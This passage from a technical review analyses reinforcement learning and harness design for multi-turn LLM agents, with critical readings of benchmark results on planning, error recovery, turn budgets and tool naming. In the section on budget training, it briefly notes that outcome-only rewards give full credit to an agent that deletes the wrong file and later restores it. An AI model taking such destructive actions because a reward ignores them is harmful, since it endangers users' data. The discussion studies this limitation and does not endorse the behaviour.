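All these experiments start from a model whose pretraining data the experimenters didn't choose. If the model shows a skill after RL, they can't check whether it had already learned that skill in pretraining. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training a model with 100 million parameters from scratch.

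The model is trained and tested in a crafting game with three domains: alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. Each domain has 4,000 items in 200 categories, arranged in five levels, and recipes that turn lower-level items into higher-level ones. The agent receives a target, a starting inventory and a few useless items. To make a "Star Elixir", for example, it needs two intermediate products, one of which is made from two others. The prompt doesn't contain the recipes, so the model has to learn them in training. Each turn, the agent combines items and sees the result, and it has at most 20 turns per attempt. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The test uses items from training in new combinations.

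One version of the model learned to write out a plan before each action, stating the target, recalling the recipe and checking the inventory, while another learned only the actions. Writing out the plan raised the success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks and by 46 percentage points on long ones.

Men and colleagues then varied the number of longer trajectories in the training data. The table shows the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

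| Training data | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All short trajectories | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All short and 5% of the middle ones | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All short and middle | Not compared here | 2.7% |
| All short and middle, and 5% of the long ones | Not compared here | 11.5% |
| All short and middle, and 50% of the long ones | Not compared here | 78.5% |

A model that had seen only short tasks almost never combined the same recipes into a longer plan. Adding 5% of the middle trajectories changed this, though they made up only about 2% of the training examples. Men and colleagues say that adding 5% of the long trajectories raised success on long tasks from 0% to 11.5%, but the fairer baseline is the 2.7% that the model reached with all the short and middle data.

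The results are also uneven. Adding the 5% of long trajectories cut the success rate of single attempts at middle tasks from 88% to 42%, and adding 50% brought it back to 88%. Nothing about the tasks explains the drop, so individual training runs may vary a lot. The large jumps in the table are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

### Where each method works

Men and colleagues mixed bad examples into the pretraining data to see what later training could repair. The good examples followed four patterns of careful planning. The bad ones followed patterns in which the agent picks items without planning and often picks the wrong ones. They then trained each model further on alchemy tasks alone, with either GRPO or on-policy distillation. The table gives the success rate of single attempts, averaged over short, middle and long tasks in all three domains. Each of the last two columns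 has three figures, for further training on short, middle and long tasks.

| Good and bad patterns in pretraining | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 0 bad | 79.3% | 79.4%, 79.0%, 79.2% | 77.6%, 77.9%, 78.2% |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 26.1% | 36.2%, 39.6%, 38.5% | 42.7%, 41.4%, 41.3% |
| 4 good, 8 bad | 15.2% | 22.6%, 14.9%, 13.6% | 33.6%, 34.1%, 33.8% |

With clean pretraining data, neither method helped. The model already planned well, and Men and colleagues think its remaining failures came from gaps in its knowledge of specific recipes. They expect SFT to fill those gaps more effectively.

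Both methods helped when there were equal numbers of good and bad patterns. Distillation gave the higher success rate in single attempts, but GRPO did better when the agent had eight attempts, solving 53–55% of tasks compared with 46–48% for distillation. As in the experiments on mathematics, distillation seems to have made the model's attempts more alike.

With twice as many bad patterns as good ones, GRPO worked only on short tasks. The model almost never solved the longer ones, so GRPO had too few successes to reinforce, as in the chest-opening games. Distillation still worked because a teacher can correct individual tokens even in a failed attempt.

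Both methods also improved performance in domains that the further training didn't cover. After distillation on middle-length alchemy tasks, for example, the success rate of the model with equal numbers of good and bad patterns rose from 13% to 42% on alchemy tasks of that length, from 10% to 31% in farming, and from 5% to 26% in electronics. The alchemy teacher had no information about farming or electronics, so the student can't have learned those recipes from it. The student must have learned to plan more often with recipes it already had.

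This comparison favors distillation, because the teacher's training data included the test tasks and it solved every alchemy task. Even a perfect teacher can do harm if it works differently from the student. Men and colleagues trained a second teacher with different recipes for the same items, and it also scored 100%. After the student learned from this teacher, its success rate on middle-length alchemy tasks fell from 13% to 6%, but its success rate rose from 10% to 27% in farming and from 5% to 21% in electronics. The student had therefore learned to plan better but lost some of its knowledge of alchemy.

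### What controlled pretraining can show

The model with twice as many bad patterns succeeded about once in 3,840 attempts at middle-length tasks. After GRPO on short tasks, it succeeded in 5.1% of attempts and solved 21% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. Because the pretraining data contained correct plans of every length, the experimenters argue that RL made the model use a way of planning it had already learned, although by the standard of Zhai and colleagues RL would appear to have created a new ability. They also argue that a pass@k near zero is poor evidence that a model can't do long tasks.

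For a user, a model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts hardly differs from one that lacks the ability. The difference matters more to developers, who need to know whether RL on easier tasks could be enough or whether the model first needs new examples. They can't find out by checking Qwen2.5-7B's training data, because nobody outside the company that made the model knows exactly what the data contains.

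One planning pattern appeared in a model's pretraining examples for alchemy but not in those for farming. Distillation on alchemy tasks raised the pattern's share of the model's alchemy plans from 27% to 47%, but the pattern did not appear in its farming plans. Other patterns, which the model had seen in both domains, changed together in both. Distillation could therefore strengthen what the model had already learned in a domain, but it didn't transfer this pattern to another.

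These conclusions come from a model that has a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens and is about 70 times smaller than the one Zhai and colleagues used. Its pretraining used only worked examples from the game, so it was closer to SFT from scratch than to learning from books and websites. The longest tasks take 13 steps, the recipes never change, and the bad examples are much cruder than most mistakes in real data. A large model trained on many kinds of plans may combine short skills into longer ones more readily, so the share of long examples it needs could be very different.

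## Recovering from errors within a turn budget

Reinforcement learning can make an agent succeed more often on long tasks without improving most of its individual decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared small models before and after such training. The trained models chose better steps just after a mistake, but not in general. Recovery takes extra turns, so the benefit shrank or disappeared when the agent had few turns. Varying the number of turns during training largely corrected this.

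### When a tool stops working

An agent may need a new plan when a tool fails, even if it has done nothing wrong. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents cope with this, using 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. The functions have uninformative names such as "function_987", so the agent has to search their descriptions. The software disables the first correct function the agent tries and returns a message saying that it is unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. The question can still be solved, because every question has at least two solutions with no functions in common.

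In one task, the agent must find the IDs and salaries of the employees who report to Shelley. A single function can answer this from the manager's first name. With that function disabled, the agent can look up Shelley's ID with one function and pass it to a second that lists everyone who reports to her. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded this way. It first found the second function, which requires an ID, and then reworded its search for a way to get the ID until the lookup function appeared.

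Often, though, the agents found no other solution:

| Model | All functions working | First correct function disabled | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |

Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families were more accurate overall but no more resilient. Much of the difficulty was in finding the other functions, since the right one never appeared in the agent's search results in 53–66% of the failures. Disabling one of the three relevant functions barely lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy when its prompt contained only those three, but accuracy fell below 40% when dozens of irrelevant functions were added.

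The drop in accuracy may come from a harder search rather than a poor reaction to the error. An agent probably tries the easier solution first, so the remaining one would be harder to find even if no error had occurred. A fairer test would remove the first function from the library before the agent starts. If accuracy fell just as far, the agents would have trouble searching, and training them to handle errors would help little.

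Wang and colleagues also removed every useful function, so that the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often gave up, but Qwen2.5 usually kept trying.

These models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when all the solutions were available, about 30% when only one was left, and 11.4% when that one was the longest. A longer solution is harder even for an agent that recovers perfectly. Tools that silently returned useless values did more harm than tools that returned an error message.

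Better search would not have been enough for these agents. In failed runs with blocked solutions, 71% of the unhelpful calls came after the agent had already found a tool that would have made progress. More persistence didn't help much either, as most models gained less than five percentage points when Liu and colleagues told agents to continue exploring after a wrong answer.

### Comparing decisions from the same state

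Success rates can't show which of an agent's decisions have improved, because a trained agent gets into different situations from an untrained one. Zhu and colleagues therefore put the starting model and the RL model in identical states, with the same history and the same turns remaining. They took half of the states from each model's attempts, so that neither would be on more familiar ground. The main comparison used Qwen3-4B before and after training with GRPO. From each state $s$, each model $\pi$ produced 16 possible next actions, and the researchers averaged their quality:

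$$\bar{q}_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} q(s, a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

This requires a reliable score $q$ for a single action, which few tasks provide. DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake both do. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the results of some tests, and can revise the program. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes. In the game FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The map is known and moves have predictable results, so a program can calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. Each extra move multiplies the value by 0.95, so a move that makes the route two steps longer lowers the value by about 10%.

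The RL model chose better actions in fewer than half of the ordinary states:

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States just after an error where the RL model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing from an error, starting model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing from an error, RL model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

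The RL model may have tied in some of the ordinary states where it was not better, but its average quality in ordinary states was also slightly lower. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for completing tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. This is probably because the reward depends only on the outcome. A program that fails at first and passes on the fourth turn gets the same reward as one that is right immediately, so training does little to encourage a correct first program.

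### How good is the evidence on recovery?

The error states are artificial, and the researchers describe them as proxies. For FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting position if it was farther from the goal. For DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, edit the agent's program and kept versions that passed fewer tests. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to fix because the reasoning that produced them is still in its record.

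Another possible explanation for the FrozenLake result is that the RL model is better at navigating from unusual positions, whether or not an error led to them. The best move in the game depends only on the agent's position and remaining turns, not on how it got there. Some of the advantage could also come from weaker self-conditioning.

RL also raised success on tasks started from scratch, so the higher success rates after an error don't by themselves show that training helps especially after errors. Showing that would require comparing them with success rates from ordinary states, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

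The correction rates mentioned earlier, 41.4% for the RL model and 27.2% for the starting model, come from real errors on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The test used 191 partial attempts that contained a failed tool call, 100 from the starting model and 91 from the RL model. The RL model corrected about 79 of the failed calls and the starting model about 52, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, the RL model removed an argument that the tool didn't accept instead of repeating the mistake. The RL model still failed to correct most of the calls.

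The RL model's advantage also grew during an attempt. Its early choices were no better than the starting model's, and sometimes worse, and only its later choices were better.

### Fewer turns, smaller gains

An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes should do worse when it has fewer turns to fix them. Zhu and colleagues tested this using Pass@(k,T), with eight attempts per task and different turn limits. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once. The last column is for BudgetMix, their modified training method.

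| Task | Turns allowed | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% of 10 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | All 10 | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| FrozenLake | 25% of 70 | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| FrozenLake | All 70 | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| BFCL | 25% of 24 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| BFCL | All 24 | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 25% of 10 | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
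| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | All 10 | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the score by 7 to 20 points with the full turn budget, but lowered it on all four tasks with a quarter of the budget. Three of these losses are small enough to be chance, but the 11-point loss on DeepCoder-MT is hard to dismiss. The researchers trained two sizes of model with three RL algorithms, and all six trained versions did worse than their starting models on this task with a quarter of the budget. With half the budget, the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B outscored its starting model on every task.

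A tight turn limit makes some tasks impossible, but that can't explain the result on DeepCoder-MT, where a correct first program is always enough. The prompt also included the number of turns remaining, so the limit wasn't hidden from the model. But the RL model had trained only with the full budget, so it had never had to act differently when few turns remained.

These figures are for eight attempts. Someone who runs the agent once could see a larger or smaller loss.

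### What the likelihood analysis adds

Better recovery would explain why the RL model completes more tasks without choosing better actions in general. Zhu and colleagues looked for further evidence in the probabilities that the two models give to each other's attempts. They first calculated how unlikely each action was under the starting model, using its negative log-likelihood:

$$-\sum_{j} \log p_B(w_j \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

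where $h$ is the history, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the action, and $p_B$ is the starting model's probability for each token. A higher value means a less likely action. On Terminal-Bench, the average was 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. The researchers conclude that the RL model mostly takes actions that the starting model might also have taken.

They then compared the probabilities of whole attempts:

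$$\sum_{t} \big[ \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_B(r_t \mid h_t) \big]$$

where $r_t$ is everything the agent wrote in turn $t$, and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ and $\pi_B$ are the two models' probabilities for it. A positive total means that the attempt is more likely under the RL model. The total reached about 228 for the RL model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting model's. A large gap remained when the researchers compared attempts of similar length. They suggest that RL teaches a model to combine plausible actions into long attempts that the starting model would almost never produce.

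That may be right, but the first measurement covers only the action, while the second also includes the reasoning before it. If training changed how the model words its reasoning, the second total would rise even if the agent took the same actions. The gap of 1.95 between individual actions isn't negligible either, because it corresponds to a factor of about seven in probability, which compounds over a long attempt. And a model that is very unlikely to reproduce one attempt word for word may still solve the task in another way.

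### Training with different budgets

BudgetMix keeps the reward and the algorithm but varies the number of turns. If a task's full budget is $T_{\max}$, the software chooses one of these limits with equal probability:

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{10}\, T_{\max} \right\rceil, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, 10$$

On BFCL, where the full budget is 24 turns, the possible limits are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24. With GRPO, all 16 attempts in a group get the same limit, so no attempt benefits from having more turns than the others. The prompt states the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns without succeeding gets no reward. On DeepCoder-MT, one group in ten gets a single turn, so its attempts are rewarded only if the first program is correct.

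Compared with ordinary RL, BudgetMix raised scores by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the turn budget, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. These averages cover both model sizes, all four tasks and all three algorithms. At the full budget the average gain was about 1.3 points, so the improvement with few turns did not make long attempts worse overall. The quality of single actions also stayed stable or rose slightly during training.

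Some of this gain only reverses harm from ordinary RL. For Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder-MT at a quarter of the budget, BudgetMix scored 14 points higher than GRPO but less than 3 points higher than the starting model. On the other three tasks, it scored between 3 and 7 points higher than the starting model.

In the BudgetMix tests, the agent always knew its limit, whereas a real agent may be cut off without warning. The method also doesn't penalise harmful actions. An agent that deletes the wrong file and restores it within the limit still gets the full reward, even though in practice the file might be impossible to restore. Rewarding good individual actions would be a more direct solution. On FrozenLake, using the exact value of each move as a reward largely removed the weakness at low budgets, but most tasks have no such values. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each action instead, but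 this did not help consistently.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also draws budgets at random, but subtracts a penalty when an attempt exceeds its budget and adjusts the size of the penalty for each budget during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) sets the limit at the 90th percentile of the lengths of the agent's own successful attempts. In its experiments on BFCL and AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, budgets that differed by a factor of two led to about the same reward, so the extra turns mostly added computation. Setting the limit this way saves that computation but doesn't prepare an agent for a much tighter limit after training.

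### More turns than in training

An agent can also get more turns in testing than it had in training. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with at most 16 turns per task and tested them with 64. A language model generated the training tasks automatically by writing a command-line task, building the files and software the task needed, and writing tests for the result. The researchers kept only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 attempts, about half of the total. They used the remaining 3,255 tasks for RL, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise.

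The gains were large on new tasks from the same process but small on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks people wrote:

| Model | New generated tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the best result amounts to about six solved tasks per run, up from one. Over five runs, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 12 tasks at least once and never solved the other 77. Gandhi and colleagues report that 39% of these 77 failures involved loops, in which the agent repeated the same commands, 26% involved running out of turns, and 49% ended early with a wrong solution. These shares add up to 114% because some tasks had both of the first two problems:

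| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent looped but did not run out of turns | 19 |
| The agent ran out of turns but did not loop | 9 |
| The agent looped and ran out of turns | 11 |
| The agent stopped early with a wrong solution | 38 |

Loops and exhausted turns therefore account for 39 of the 77 failures, just over half, although the paper describes them as dominant. A larger turn budget would probably have helped with few of these tasks, because only nine ran out of turns without looping, and an agent stuck in a loop would just repeat itself for longer. Many of the early wrong answers were in specialised fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, where the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge.

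Gandhi and colleagues also measured command diversity, which is the number of different commands after the first error divided by the total number after it. It averaged 0.49 in successful tasks and 0.18 in tasks that failed in loops. They take this as a sign that exploring alternatives after an error is crucial. But a loop consists of repeated commands, so low diversity is part of what defines a loop and can't explain why it started. The agent may have been copying a failed command from its record, as very small models did in Gumaan's experiments, or it may have been unable to produce a better one.

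The increase from 16 turns in training to 64 in testing could have contributed to the loops, since the agent had never practised the later part of a long attempt. No experiment tested this by training with longer attempts. The results also don't show how often the models looped before training, so we can't tell whether RL made loops more or less common. Allowing more turns in testing than in training isn't always a problem. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld with 50 turns and allowed 100 in testing, which helped most on the hardest tasks and on apps not seen in training. The 50-turn limit was chosen to be long enough for successful attempts at hard tasks.

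Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 have risen quickly since then. *SETA* (2026) reports 12% for a trained Qwen3-8B, and *Tmax* (2026) reports 33% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Better starting models explain part of the increase. Qwen3.5-9B scores 20.2% with no further training, three times the score of the best model from *Endless Terminals*. GPT-5.5 scores 82.7%.

### Practising recovery

Ordinary RL improves recovery only as a side effect. Several newer methods instead train the agent from states in which something has already gone wrong. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool calls. When a call fails during training, the software adds an error message to the record and has the model make a group of new attempts from that point, which GRPO then compares with each other. If the call had a valid format but the wrong content, a second language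 model writes the error message. This second model can see the correct call but is told not to reveal it.

On BFCL, Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after practising recovery from errors. Most of the extra four points came from informative error messages, since the model scored only 44.00% when trained with a generic message. Extra training by itself did not explain the gain, because ordinary GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of updates as the recovery method.

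The recovery rate, the share of tasks with at least one error that the agent still completed, was 5.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. This figure is harder to interpret than a comparison of agents starting from identical states, because if a better agent makes errors only on harder tasks, its recovery rate can fall even though it has become better at recovering.

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to recover from its own failed attempts. When an attempt at a terminal task fails, the software saves the files and running programs as the agent left them. The agent then makes 16 attempts to finish the task from that state, knowing only that the earlier attempt failed. Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 recoveries by a stronger model. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%, while a version trained with ordinary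 GRPO reached 28.0%. The difference between the two trained versions is about six of the 89 tasks, so it could be partly chance.

The improvement carried over to three other harnesses, where the agent scored 7 to 12 points higher than the starting model. Xie and colleagues also had a language model judge how often the agent recovered from five types of error, and checked its judgements by hand. The agent recovered from each type more often than the version trained with GRPO. But even after practising recovery, its recovery rate was at most 32% for every type except mistakes in using commands, so it usually failed to recover from a bad plan or a faulty program.

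Information supplied while the agent works can help more than training. In *Bench2Robust*, tool failures lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. The paper tested Qwen3-4B with a memory that listed substitute tools, rules for retrying, and how often agents had recovered from each type of error. On customer-service tasks with failing tools, the memory raised success from 20.1% to 36.9%. RL raised it to 26.4%, and the two together to 40.8%, with almost no change when the tools worked normally. But the memory was specific to these tools, and the software updated it after each task using the benchmark's record of whether the agent had succeeded. Agents in real use seldom get such reliable feedback. RL needed no such feedback after training, but its benefit was smaller elsewhere, at 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL.

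## Training on an agent's own failures, or redesigning its harness

In *Bench2Robust*, a list of substitute tools helped an agent more than reinforcement learning did, so some tool-use failures may be fixable without changing the model's weights. Developers can turn a record of failed attempts into training tasks or use it to decide what to change in the harness. Some of the largest gains so far have come from harness changes. But the same change can help one model a lot and make another worse, which complicates comparisons of untuned models.

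### Turning failures into training tasks

*SENTINEL* builds its training tasks from the agent's latest mistakes. The researchers tested the method on the retail part of Tau2-Bench, where the agent handles customer service for a shop and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to look up orders, follow the shop's rules, and cancel, exchange or return items. Training repeats these steps:

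1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task in a batch of 16.
2. After every 12 batches, the software collects attempts that earned a reward below 0.5. It removes duplicates and adds some successful attempts for contrast.
3. A language model compares the failed attempts with the correct actions and looks for recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong version of a product or never carrying out a cancellation.
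4. Another component writes up to ten new tasks meant to provoke those errors. If the agent confuses similar products, for example, the new customer asks for one that differs from others only in size or colour.
5. The new tasks join the training pool, and training continues with GRPO.

Each new task needs a correct solution, but a language model that writes the request and the solution together may produce a mismatched pair. The software therefore starts with tool calls that work in the simulated shop, then writes a request that should lead to them. The main text describes these calls as newly explored, but in the appendix's prompt they come from a task the agent has failed, which would make the "new" task an old one with a different request.

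An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the shop's database ends up correct and the customer gets the right information. The software subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes an order without the required identity check, 0.15 for each immediate repeat of a call, and 0.1 for a malformed call.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in a single attempt. The second column starts from a version that the researchers had first fine-tuned on 2,872 example trajectories.

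| Reinforcement learning | Released model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| On a fixed set of tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| On tasks built from failures | 74.9% | 78.1% |

Training on tasks built from the agent's failures worked better than training on fixed tasks from both starting points. However, supervised fine-tuning alone, on ordinary examples, did almost as well as training the released model on the failure-based tasks.

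The paper also reports pass^k, the probability that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed (pass@k requires only one success). For three attempts, it was 43.2% for the released model, 47.4% after RL on fixed tasks and 51.2% after RL on tasks built from failures. Dividing these figures by the single-attempt success rates gives the chance that, after one success, two more attempts also succeed, which is 65%, 69% and 68% respectively. RL on tasks built from failures therefore produced more successes than RL on fixed tasks but didn't make the agent more consistent.

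The evidence comes from one small model in one shop, and no ablation shows which part of the method matters. The agent may have improved because of the diagnosis or just because it had new tasks to train on. Adding the same number of new tasks without any diagnosis would test this. The test used new customers and orders but the same tools and rules as the training. The paper also doesn't report how often each error occurred on the test before and after training, so we don't know whether the targeted errors became rarer, even though the agent succeeded more often.

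### Choosing helpers to match the failures

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also diagnoses failures but doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-4o sorts an agent's failed attempts into four types: breaking a rule, misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the conversation, and stopping early. The system then chooses from a fixed set of helpers, which add information to the agent's prompt before it acts. They include a memory of the customer's recent messages, a planner, and a component that picks out the relevant rules. On τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench, the system most often chose the memory and the rule finder.

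The table compares FAMA's single-attempt success with that of the best of three alternatives: plain function calling, a prompt called ReAct that has the agent write a thought before each action, and an earlier system called IRMA that uses its helpers on every task.

| Agent's model | Retail, best alternative | Retail, FAMA | Airline, best alternative | Airline, FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 37.6% |
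| Qwen3-14B | 32.6% | 37.9% | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.0% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5% | 44.2% | 26.4% | 29.2% |

These gains are much smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 27%, which comes from ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 23.3% to 50.0% on that test, but it had only 30 tasks, so the gain was eight tasks, and ReAct alone achieved four of them.

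The helpers always ran on Qwen2.5-72B, whatever model the agent used. Qwen3-4B was therefore getting advice from a model 18 times its size, which may explain much of its improvement. When the agent was also Qwen2.5-72B, the gain on retail tasks was less than one point. IRMA's helpers ran on the same large model and often did worse, so choosing the right helpers seems to matter. But Saeidi and colleagues diagnosed failures on the same benchmark tasks they used for the final test, so new tasks would give a fairer estimate.

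The helpers also use more computation. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the average number of generated tokens more than doubled, from 1,131 with ReAct to 2,440 with FAMA, and the average time rose from 49 to 57 seconds. The paper's overhead figure of about 30% is the helpers' share of the new total, not the increase over ReAct.

### Renaming the tools

Some failures need an even simpler change. Small models often call a tool by a plausible name that isn't on the list they were given. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, suggest that the models use names that were common in their pretraining data. Their method, PA-Tool, renames the tools to suit the model.

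The software shows the model a description of a tool and asks it for a name 32 times. It then scores each suggestion $s_i$ by counting the others that resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{I}\big(d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the longest name has 15 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most three edits apart. The name with the highest score replaces the original, and the harness translates between the two. Parameter names get the same treatment.

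On MetaTool, a test of choosing tools, this made Llama 3.1 8B invent 80% fewer tool names. Its accuracy at recognising that no suitable tool was available rose from 53.5% to 66.0%. On another benchmark, RoTBench, it chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%.

Familiarity may not be the main reason, because the new names were often also more informative, such as "ascii_converter" instead of "Figlet". Software developers preferred the new name in about half of all comparisons and the old one in about a tenth. When two annotators renamed the tools by hand, Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.5% on the questions with no suitable tool. Using only the model's most frequent suggestion gave 66.4%, so the similarity score added nothing on this test.

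Lee and colleagues also compared renaming with supervised fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples, using a fifth of the MetaTool questions. On questions with no suitable tool, renaming raised accuracy from 55.1% to 67.2%. Fine-tuning raised it only to 57.1%, and renaming the tools after fine-tuning did not raise it further. Fine-tuning did slightly better at choosing tools for a particular user's situation, with 77.6% against 75.9% for renaming.

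A harness can also prevent invented tool names by letting the model write only names on the list. On RoTBench, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for renaming. Results on MetaTool were mixed, since the model can still pick the valid name of the wrong tool.

Renaming helped much less on whole tasks. On τ-bench retail, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, and its invented-name errors fell only from 115 to 98. Most of the difficulty in these conversations must come from something other than the names.

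### Moving the rules into the tools

An earlier system, Thinker, shows how much a harness can do when its designers know the task well. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, built it for τ-bench retail without fine-tuning. They put the shop's rules into state machines, programs that allow only certain actions at each stage. For example, an agent must get the customer's consent before changing an order, so the first call to make a change is only a trial run. It checks the details and returns a message asking the customer to confirm. The order changes only after the agent reports that the customer agreed.

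Thinker also gives some tools a language model of their own. To find "the most expensive shoes in size 9", for example, the main agent passes the request to a search tool. The tool's model turns the request into a filter, and ordinary code applies the filter to the product list. The table shows the success rate as the researchers added each change.

| Harness | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
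| Basic | 68.3% | 49.6% |
| Several tool calls at once | 71.7% | 50.6% |
| Tools with their own model | 71.8% | 60.9% |
| Improved lookup tools | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Rules as state machines | 80.3% | 77.9% |
| Trimmed context and revised prompts | 82.6% | 81.9% |

The tools with their own model added ten points for Llama and almost nothing for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama gained more from delegating because it reasoned less well. The state machines helped both Llama and GPT-4o.

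The researchers corrected or clarified 18 of the benchmark's tasks for both Thinker and the baselines, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores aren't comparable with other published results. A larger limitation is that the state machines contain one shop's rules, so an airline would need new state machines.

### Training a model to use its harness

Training and harness changes can also work together. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with access to 257 tools across 28 servers. Full descriptions of these tools would take up much of a small model's context window, so the harness lists only their names at first, and the agent requests the descriptions it needs. In a further change, the agent writes Python programs that call the tools, which keeps intermediate results out of the prompt.

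Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning on 304 tasks. Another language model, o4-mini, then scored how well the agent fulfilled each test task, from 0 to 10. One test used the servers from training, and the other added 11 new ones.

| Qwen3-4B, with tool names listed first | Servers from training | With new servers |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 2.36 | 2.96 |
| Python programs | 2.94 | 2.76 |
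| Reinforcement learning | 3.48 | 3.73 |
| Both | 3.91 | 3.79 |

Reinforcement learning helped more than Python programs on both tests. Gupta and colleagues claim a strong positive interaction, meaning that the two changes together gain more than the sum of their separate gains. On the servers used in training, Python programs alone gained 0.58 and reinforcement learning alone gained 1.12, which would add up to a score of 4.06. The score with both changes was 3.91, so there was no positive interaction. On new servers, the separate gains would add up to a score of 3.53, and the score with both was 3.79, which supports the claim. Python programs slightly hurt the untrained model on the new servers and slightly helped the trained one, though differences this small could be noise.

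A much larger model did worse in the new harness. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 4.38 when its prompt described every tool and 3.62 when the prompt initially gave only their names. Gupta and colleagues think this is because its developers hadn't trained it to work from a partial view of the tools. They didn't test this explanation by training the model to do so, but another of their measures fits it. The model's score for giving tools the right arguments fell from 4.82 to 3.46, as we might expect if it often called tools without first requesting their descriptions.

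The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the harness. The trained Qwen3-4B, with Python programs, scored higher than Kimi when Kimi saw only the names, but lower when Kimi saw full descriptions. A developer choosing a model should compare the models with each in the harness that suits it best, while a researcher studying the effect of training needs to hold the harness fixed.

### Scores depend on the match between model and harness

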